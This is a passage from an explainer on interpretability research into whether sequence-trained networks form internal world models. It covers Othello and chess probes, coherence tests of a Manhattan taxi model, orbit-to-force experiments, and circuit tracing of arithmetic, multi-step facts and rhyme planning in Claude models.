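An edit can put the activations into a state that no real input would produce, and the network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. When Karvonen added too much of the skill direction, the network produced illegal moves and random characters. Even his successful deletions made the probe's output for other pawns less distinct. In Othello, the predictions after an edit matched the legal moves on the intended board almost exactly, which would be very unlikely if the edit had put the network in a meaningless state. Interventions on language rarely have such a precise expected answer, so this problem is harder to rule out there.

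Failed edits are also ambiguous because later layers can restore the old information, as they did in the first Othello experiments. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only after they edited enough layers. A researcher who edited one layer and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the network didn't use its internal representation of the board. In Karvonen's smaller network, edits to a single layer succeeded between 7.7% and 85.5% of the time, depending on the layer.

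A more basic problem is that the result can depend on how researchers map activations to the states they supposedly encode. Researchers often say that a network implements an algorithm if changing the activations has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm, a relation called *causal abstraction*. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. Such a map could work like a huge codebook, with a separate entry for every pattern of activations. To "change a variable", the researcher would look up a pattern that already leads to the desired output and put it in, so the test would succeed whatever the network was doing.

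Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps. But that assumes networks encode features linearly, and Sutter and colleagues argue that without this assumption there is no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. Their proof weakens the evidence from the first Othello edits, which used a nonlinear probe, more than the evidence from later ones. In the later edits, Nanda and colleagues used the same few directions in every game, and they had fitted those directions to read the board, not to produce the right moves. They chose the size of the edit and which layers to edit, but those choices leave far less freedom than a codebook.

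### From board games to text

The Othello and chess networks are counterexamples to the claim that training on sequences of symbols can produce only surface statistics, but they can't show how often a model trained on ordinary text learns something similar. The Othello network had 25 million parameters and learned only one game. The report on heuristics suggests that this spare capacity may have made it easier for the network to store many special rules.

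Models trained on board games are also unusually easy to test. The researchers knew every part of the game's world, and in the random games the current board contains everything that helps predict the next legal move. The Gradient's article points out that researchers know only a small part of whatever world model a real language model may have, and they need ways to edit one part without disturbing the rest.

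In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments with 200,000 random Othello games, all seven models made more illegal moves when they started from their text-trained versions than when they were trained from scratch. Flan-T5, a Google model, had an error rate of 45.0% with text pretraining and 21.2% without it. If pretraining had taught the models a general skill of tracking a changing situation, that skill might have given them a head start. However, the moves were bare tokens with no hint that they belonged to a board game, so a model could have had the skill without applying it.

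## Whether the internal model is coherent

A coherent internal model would treat two lists of moves alike when both lead to the same board. The edits to the Othello network couldn't test this. Researchers have often judged such networks by how many of their predicted moves are legal, but Vafa, Chen and colleagues show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that a model can score almost perfectly on this test without tracking the board at all.

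### Almost always legal

Their example is a version of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal unless its column is full. Suppose a model always gives each column a probability of 1/7. On a board with 1,000 rows, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, and no column is full in $(1000/1001)^7$, or about 99.3%, of all states. The model therefore predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states without using any information about the board.

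Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model predicts perfectly, accepting every legal token and no illegal one in every state, it also gets every longer sequence right. The Connect-4 model shows that this guarantee does not extend to a model that is only nearly perfect.

### Compression and distinction

The new tests apply to any world that is a *deterministic finite automaton*. Such a world has a finite number of states, a starting state, and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and token. Othello and a street map with a driver on it are examples.

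MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) describes a simpler one, a frog on a row of lily pads. Suppose there are five pads, and the frog starts on pad 1 and calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves. The state is the number of the pad. On pads 2, 3 and 4 all three calls are possible, so a model could confuse these pads and still never predict an impossible next call from them. The difference shows up only in longer sequences. For example, "right, right, right" is possible from pad 2 but not from pad 3.

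*Sequence compression* measures whether a model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. "Right" and "right, right, left" both put the frog on pad 2. If the model accepts "right, right, right" after only one of them, it has made a compression error. Trained networks give every token a nonzero probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted only if each of its tokens has a probability above 1%.

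*Sequence distinction* measures whether a model tells different states apart. Four continuations of up to four calls are possible from pad 2 but fail at the last call from pad 3: three "rights" in a row, or three "rights" with one "stay" somewhere before the last "right". Suppose the model distinguishes the two pads by three continuations, two of which are among these four. Its distinction recall is 2/4, or 0.5, because it found two of the four real differences. Its distinction precision is 2/3, or 0.67, because two of the three differences it found are real.

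Both tests are necessary. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board accepts the same continuations after every history, so it would pass the compression test perfectly, but its distinction recall is 0.

The compression test is also very strict. For each pair of histories in the experiments below, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations, and the pair failed if the model treated even one of them differently after the two histories. If each continuation had an independent 2% chance of being treated differently, the pair would pass only $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%, of the time. A low score can therefore come from many small errors as well as from a serious failure to track the state.

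### Driving through Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. They generated three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination, the compass direction of each turn, and an end marker. They trained transformers from scratch on each kind of route, so these models had never processed ordinary text.

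The models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time for pairs of places they hadn't seen together. The shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible 97% of the time. The table compares the older tests with the new ones.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Current intersection read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
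| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model told different states apart almost perfectly but failed the compression test half the time. It scored 100% when the test used only the next turn, so its inconsistencies appeared only over longer continuations. It also trained on 4.7 billion tokens, compared with 1.7 billion for the traffic model and 0.12 billion for the shortest-path model, so its advantage may not come entirely from the kind of route it trained on.

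The team then drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from each model. Their program used real streets wherever it could and invented a street only when a route took a turn that didn't exist. The random-walk model's map still contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When the team added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

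In the last test, the program sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model still produced a valid route.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
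| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

When the program chose the legal turn that the model considered least likely, the random-walk model's success at the 75% setting fell to 51%.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two original Othello networks. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, so it treats different move orders alike when they lead to the same board. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall. When they replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, the first network finished 97% of games without an illegal move and the second only 5%. Next-token training can evidently produce a coherent model, but here it did so only with the random games, not with the much smaller set of championship games.

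The team also gave general-purpose language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but scored only 0.21 for compression, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. These compression scores are weaker evidence of incoherence than they seem, because each model judged the same five statements after two equivalent sets of clues and failed if any pair of answers differed. A model that judged 90% of statements correctly, with independent errors, would match on all five only about 37% of the time. All eight models also date from 2024 or earlier.

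### Inside the taxi model

The reconstructed map comes entirely from the routes the model produced. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the random-walk model's activations instead and reached a very different conclusion.

For each intersection, researchers averaged the model's activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in activation space. On new rides, these directions correctly identified 99.6% of the intersections at least 90% of the time.

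To test whether the model used these directions, the researchers "teleported" the taxi. They picked two intersections that were each one turn away from the same destination but required different turns. When the model had driven to one of them, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the other's. The model then chose the turn that was correct from the other intersection in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they added a random intersection's direction and 0% when they made no edit.

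They tested the streets in a similar way. They added the direction for an intersection, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew the most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the correct next intersection out of 4,516 candidates. Linear probes found the correct one 89.2% of the time, even from intersections left out of their training. Beckmann and colleagues call the internal map "highly faithful". That seems a little generous given that the linear probes were wrong about one time in ten, though some of the errors may come from the probes themselves.

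The model tracks the taxi by reading its own recent estimates of the position. Erasing those estimates in the middle of long rides lowered the accuracy of the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing all but the last six lowered it only to 91.7%.

A separate part of the activations, which the paper calls a *goal compass*, encodes the direction of the destination. Without the goal compass, the model still made legal turns at least 99.5% of the time, but it reached distant destinations on only 23% of rides instead of 94%. The model evidently uses different mechanisms for making legal turns and for reaching a destination.

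Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to *superposition*, where the model packs many features into too few dimensions to keep them separate. Most of the variation among the 4,516 intersection directions lies in 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap. For example, if the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 500 and another intersection's direction overlaps with it by 0.4, the other intersection gets a reading of 200 even without noise. Noise then has to add 300 for the two readings to match. If the true signal drops to 250, the other reading is 100 and noise has to add only 150. When noise closes this gap, the model may choose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the taxi's.

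Many of these mix-ups do no harm. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so when the model mistakes one intersection for another, the turn it chooses is often still legal. It can then use its earlier position estimates to work out where it is.

The true signal was weakest when the taxi had already made many turns and was still far from its destination. This situation accounted for only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides. In the routes used to reconstruct the map, the origin and destination were typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in ordinary rides, and this situation accounted for 5.4% of positions and 57% of the illegal turns. Repeated detours also put the taxi in this situation.

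The compression test measures something similar. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of histories, including 94 that failed the test, and in every pair the model had located itself correctly at the end of both histories. It went wrong during the continuation. When they kept the histories fixed and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

As a final check, they strengthened the correct position signal after every turn.

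| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Long routes with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

This is good evidence that the model sometimes fails because it loses track of its position. But about three-quarters of the detour failures remained even when the researchers gave the model its true position. A stronger edit might have fixed more of them, or the model may have other problems.

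### Two meanings of having a map

Vafa and colleagues say that a model has recovered the map if, after any history, it accepts exactly the legal continuations. The random-walk model clearly fails this standard, and Beckmann and colleagues don't dispute that. By their definition, a model has a map if its activations represent the intersections and streets and it uses that representation to choose its turns. The two findings are compatible, just as a driver can have an accurate map and still get lost by misjudging where they are on it.

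However, Vafa and colleagues also inferred that the model's routes were fragile because its internal map was incoherent. This no longer looks right for the random-walk model. Its map is mostly correct, and the strange streets in the reconstruction come largely from the model losing track of its position.

Using the same method on the other two models, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the traffic model. Their street probes were right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. Both models did have a goal compass, so they seem to have learned roughly which way to head without learning an accurate map. The low figures may partly reflect the method, since the probe that Vafa and colleagues trained identified the current intersection correctly more than 90% of the time in both models. Still, the results are slightly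 discouraging for language models, because these two models were trained on the routes most like the ones people drive, and people don't write at random either. But ordinary text is far more varied than a set of shortest paths.

Changing the training task might make the internal model more coherent. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add a second task to next-token prediction, which is to predict the network's next final-layer activations from only its current ones and the next token. They prove that a network that did both tasks perfectly would carry a full belief state at every position.

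Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller models trained on random walks, one with this extra task and one without. The extra task raised the accuracy of the street probes from 81.9% to 94.8%, but compression rose only from 0.523 to 0.556. The model with the extra task did worse when they added an intersection's direction and looked for the next intersection. The correct intersection was among the top five for 17.5% of streets, compared with 39.7% for the other model. So which model seems to have the better map depends on which of the two street tests is used.

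### From orbits to forces

A network might also have a coherent model but not use it on a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the *inductive bias probe* to test for this. Inductive bias is the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when limited data fit many rules. The researchers train the network briefly on a small new task and see how it extends what it has learned to new cases, whereas the probes in earlier sections read activations.

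In the frog example, they would assign each lily pad a 0 or a 1 at random, then train the network on 100 sequences of calls, each labelled with the number of the pad where the frog ends up. They would repeat this with 100 random assignments. If the network generalises by pad, two new sequences that end on the same pad should always get the same answer, and sequences that end on different pads should often get different answers. They score each property so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

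With five pads, a transformer's top prediction for the next call was always legal, but it scored 0.48 for treating the same pad alike and 0.68 for separating different pads. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same measures. On Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

The Othello networks tended to give the same answer for two different boards when both allowed the same next moves. This fits the finding by Rofin and colleagues that networks weakly encode squares that don't affect the next move. It also resembles the overlap between similar intersections in the taxi model, an overlap that Beckmann and colleagues consider helpful.

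But the same paper contains evidence of transfer. After being trained to judge which colour had more discs, the Othello transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained network given the same task. It also did better on two other questions about the board. Learning to predict moves had helped the network with new tasks, even though the inductive bias scores didn't show it.

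The best-known experiment involves planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. It did this extremely well, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. In Newton's mechanics, the state of such a system consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the force between a planet and its sun is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

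where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The team trained the network to predict these forces for our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true values, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

They then trained it on forces from thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a short formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on the distance between the planet and the sun. When the predictions came from a simple method that had access to the true state, the program found Newton's law all five times.

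This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the simple method was given the planet's mass. The network could hardly work it out from the positions, since a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit. But the missing mass can't explain the whole failure. The team also tried systems of two bodies with comparable masses, where the masses can be worked out from the orbits, and the formula was still nonsense ($F \propto m_1/e^{r}$). In the test on our solar system, they had rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass didn't matter.

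In a small side experiment, the team gave three general-purpose models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions and ten force values from each of five systems, and had them predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. The models' training text must have included Newton's law many times, but the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so the models may not have connected them with the law.

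*The Observer Effect in World Models*, a response from February 2026, argues that adapting a network in this way corrupts the physics it has already learned. The objection is reasonable, since a test that changes what it measures can mislead. On Othello, the transformer's scores hardly changed between 50 and 500 steps of extra training, which suggests that the damage there was small. However, the force experiments used 10,000 steps, so the Othello result may not apply to them.

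### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) think the design of the orbit experiment caused much of the failure. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than any others, so the network had to learn from the data which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe on the network's token vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and that points on a circular orbit turned into a blurry cloud.

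In small experiments on waves, they found that the error in this learned layout followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the vocabulary makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to compensate. They call a poor layout a "deal breaker" for learning forces, because force depends on distance. That may be too strong. The original network could hardly have predicted orbits so accurately if its later layers hadn't recovered the positions in some form.

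Using ordinary numbers instead of tokens avoids this problem, but then small errors build up as the network bases each prediction on its earlier ones. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training. With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers predicted orbits better than the best networks that used tokens.

This still didn't produce Newton's model. The deciding factor was how many earlier positions the network could read. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law gives the next position from the last two:

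$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{\|\vec r_t\|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

Here $M$ is the mass of the sun, and the last term is the effect of gravity. A network that can read only two positions needs something like this term to predict well. A network that can read 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The table shows how well linear probes could recover the quantities each approach uses.

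| Positions the network can read | Force ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks that could read more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so if the only goal is to predict the next position, training does not favour Newton's approach over Kepler's. A network that fits ellipses can have a coherent model of orbits, but it would be little help in predicting the path of a spacecraft that fires its engines. The inductive bias probe tested specifically for Newton's state, so a network can fail it and still represent orbits in some other coherent way.

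The fix depends on a simplification in Liu and colleagues' data, where $GM$ was the same for every orbit. In the original experiment, the suns' masses varied tenfold, and a network would need at least three positions to work out a sun's mass, because two give the planet's speed but not how quickly its path is bending. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes and didn't repeat the inductive bias probe on their improved networks, so it is unknown whether those networks use the forces they represent or would apply Newton's law to a new task.

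## What large models compute when they answer

Researchers know in advance what a network trained on taxi routes or orbits should track, because it has only one task. A model trained on ordinary text performs so many tasks that researchers first have to find out which of its features contribute to a particular answer. They call the parts that together produce an answer a *circuit*, and the search for them *circuit tracing*.

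### Tracing a circuit

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. So in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the feed-forward parts of a model. The second network has far more units, called features, than the original, but very few are active at once. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

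Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the imitated output of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$, the matrices $W$ hold their output weights, and $\hat y^{\,\ell}$ is the imitation of layer $\ell$'s feed-forward output. Training penalises the imitation for differing from the real output and for using many features at once. The researchers then trace an answer in four steps.

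1. They run the prompt through the model and record which features are active. Wherever the imitation is off, they add an error term to correct it. They also hold attention at the values it had in the real run. For this one prompt, the imitation now gives exactly the model's output.
2. They calculate how much each active feature adds to later ones. With attention fixed, this is a multiplication. A feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a later feature contributes 1.5 to it.
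3. They remove the features that barely affect the answer, which typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the explanation. They label the rest by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
4. They go back to the original model, suppress a group of features or swap it for another, and check whether the output changes as the trace predicts.

The last step is essential because the imitation could reach the same output by a different route.

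### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku receives "calc: 36+59=", some features estimate the size of the answer while others work out its last digit. The size estimates are made at more than one level of precision. In the roughest, features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates another for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate one for that pair of endings, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths lead the model to answer 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The model doesn't need to carry a 1, because the size estimate already includes it.

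Before it can detect the sum, the model needs a step like the feature for the pair of endings, which works something like a lookup table for pairs of digits. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one feature detected every sum of 5 directly, so that it was active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. The same four contributions can be rearranged as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those would pass the threshold too, even though neither adds up to 5.

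Ameisen and colleagues tested the trace by suppressing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the correct tens digit. When they suppressed the features for a final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. These results are good evidence that the paths are separate, but weaker evidence that the researchers understand exactly how the paths combine.

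In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku how it got 95, and it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the answer again in this conversation, they found the same parallel paths. They propose that the model learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

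The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that never mention addition. In one table of astronomical observations, a measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. In another text, a citation gave volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model correctly predicted the year 1995. The year of a volume is its number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model was evidently calculating the year rather than recalling a memorised citation, and it used a feature that it also uses for ordinary sums. This is clearer evidence of transfer than a high score on sums would be.

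### Three accounts of addition

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied arithmetic in four open models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They gave it prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem. The answer changed most when they did this to a few attention heads or to the feed-forward layers in the second half of the network. The attention heads copied the numbers to the last position, where the feed-forward layers built up the answer. When the team set every other component to its average value, these components together kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score given to the correct answer.

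About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough. Most of them followed a simple rule. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Identifying an exact answer, such as 158, takes several rules. For example, a rule for 150 to 180 and a rule for numbers ending in 8 would leave only 158, 168 and 178, and a third could single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor memorise the answers.

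They classified 91% of the important neurons as heuristics, which may be a little generous. They chose the categories by looking at the neurons, and counted a neuron as a heuristic if the problems that activated it overlapped with a category by more than 60%. They also looked for the circuit only in problems the model got right.

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark started instead from how models represent numbers. As Ameisen and colleagues describe the work, they found directions that follow a number's size and others that follow its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together these form a helix, like a spiral staircase where the height gives the size and the angle gives the remainder. Adding numbers then means adding their angles, as in the tiny transformer that added numbers modulo 113. With ten steps to a full turn, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The total is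 540 degrees, the same position as 180, which is the position of 5, the last digit of the sum. With a hundred steps to a turn, the total is 342 degrees, the position of 95. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept only these directions, the models kept much of their ability to add.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how models represent numbers, and the other two teams describe the rules models apply to them. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as rough and precise versions of the method with angles. They also found the same sort of heuristics as Nikankin and colleagues, but connected in a definite order, so they prefer the term "graph of heuristics". The accounts do disagree on some details. For instance, Haiku has features for sums that begin with a 9, which angles can't describe, so the helix is probably an incomplete description.

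None of the three is as general as column addition, which works for numbers of any length. The last digit and an estimate off by less than five are enough to determine a two-digit sum. For two seven-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in a million, or the model would need another way to find the middle digits. Still, a hundred pairs of final digits and some size estimates cover all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so the model isn't storing each answer separately and seems to have learned a method that is general over a limited range.

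### From Dallas to Austin

Unlike addition, most questions have no known correct method to compare with the model's. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The model also used a shortcut alongside these steps.

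When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas probably wouldn't do that. Some swaps with places that aren't US states needed a stronger edit to work, perhaps because those places fit less naturally into a circuit for states.

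### One concept in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model combined features for "opposite" and "small" with separate features for the language of the answer. Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed to be shared, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three traces.

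To test this, the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym for "small" in the right language each time. Replacing the features for size with ones for heat produced opposites of "hot", and replacing the language features changed only the language. The synonym edit worked only at about four times the features' normal strength, so the model was in a rather unnatural state.

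In a broader test, the team compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. Those languages have few tokens in common, so counts of neighbouring words don't easily explain the shared features, unless the model learned them from translations in its training text. However, the shared features for "large" are connected more strongly to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

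### Planning a rhyme

Haiku seems to plan ahead when it writes rhymes, a possibility that Rofin and colleagues had left open. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and they influenced the words before the rhyme, such as "like". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead.

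The team then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. One line listed as a success ends with "a timid hare", so the count may have been lenient, or the feature may encode the animal more than the word. The edit worked only at the line break, which is where a plan would have to be. But the team found such features in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not plan ahead in the others, or the imitation may lack the relevant features.

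### What a trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples come from that quarter. The examples therefore show that a large model can work this way, but not how often it does.

Attention is the largest gap in these traces. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The trace shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally", but not why attention picked out that word, because the method takes attention as given. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the trace likewise leaves out the step in which the model identifies 1945 as correct.

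The features may not be the right units. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", looked for a feature that was active in all of them, and found none. Larger imitations tended to have even narrower features. The researchers deal with this by grouping features by hand, which leaves room for error. Even in addition, where they could check every case, they first thought that the feature for 6 and 9 detected any sum ending in 5. Labels for vaguer things, such as reasons to refuse a request, are presumably less reliable.

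The imitation can also behave differently from the model. When the team made the same change to both, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew over the following layers. The edits to the real model are therefore much better evidence than the traces. The edits are still open to criticism because the researchers usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, although they fixed their labels and groups before measuring the results.

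### Representations that many tasks can use

If a model has a general representation of France, it should be able to use it for questions about the capital, the language and the continent. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested this on newer Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory of the brain in which information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many specialised processes can read. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe several rounds of questions to the team in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and the team revised its paper partly in response. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, and *J-Space*, an outside explainer, concludes that the results don't demonstrate it or rule it out.

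The method doesn't need an imitation network. It gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, by asking how a small change in the residual stream would affect what the model writes. For layer $\ell$, the team calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at position $t$ and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its last version at the same or a later position. They averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts, which removes effects peculiar to one text. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into token scores as usual gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

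For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the direction for "spider" already contained some "8".

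To test whether one representation serves many tasks, they made the same swap in prompts that asked different questions. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Andreas had pointed to edits that made Sundar Pichai the head of Apple without changing related facts. In this experiment, related answers did change together, although replacing one country with another is easier than altering a single fact about it.

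In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed the question. The swap had no effect on some tasks.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency used before the euro | peseta | franc |
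| Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage, with a French sentence inserted, changes language | yes | yes |

The model must have had information about Spanish in some other form to keep writing it. A similar experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued the text, it broke its lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared on the list of words. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers did appear on the list. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but didn't move the line breaks.

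About 25 of these shared directions are meaningfully active at a time, and they explain at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The researchers split a fuller representation of each intermediate concept into the part along the shared directions and a much larger remainder. Swapping the shared part changed 61% of answers as predicted, while swapping the remainder changed 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they also prevented the remainder from affecting the shared directions in later layers.

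They also removed the ten strongest directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

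It would be hard to explain with surface statistics alone why one edit changes the answers to several different questions in the right way. But much of what the model does well, including writing fluent Spanish, doesn't depend on the shared directions. An internal intuition can therefore be available to many tasks or only one, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

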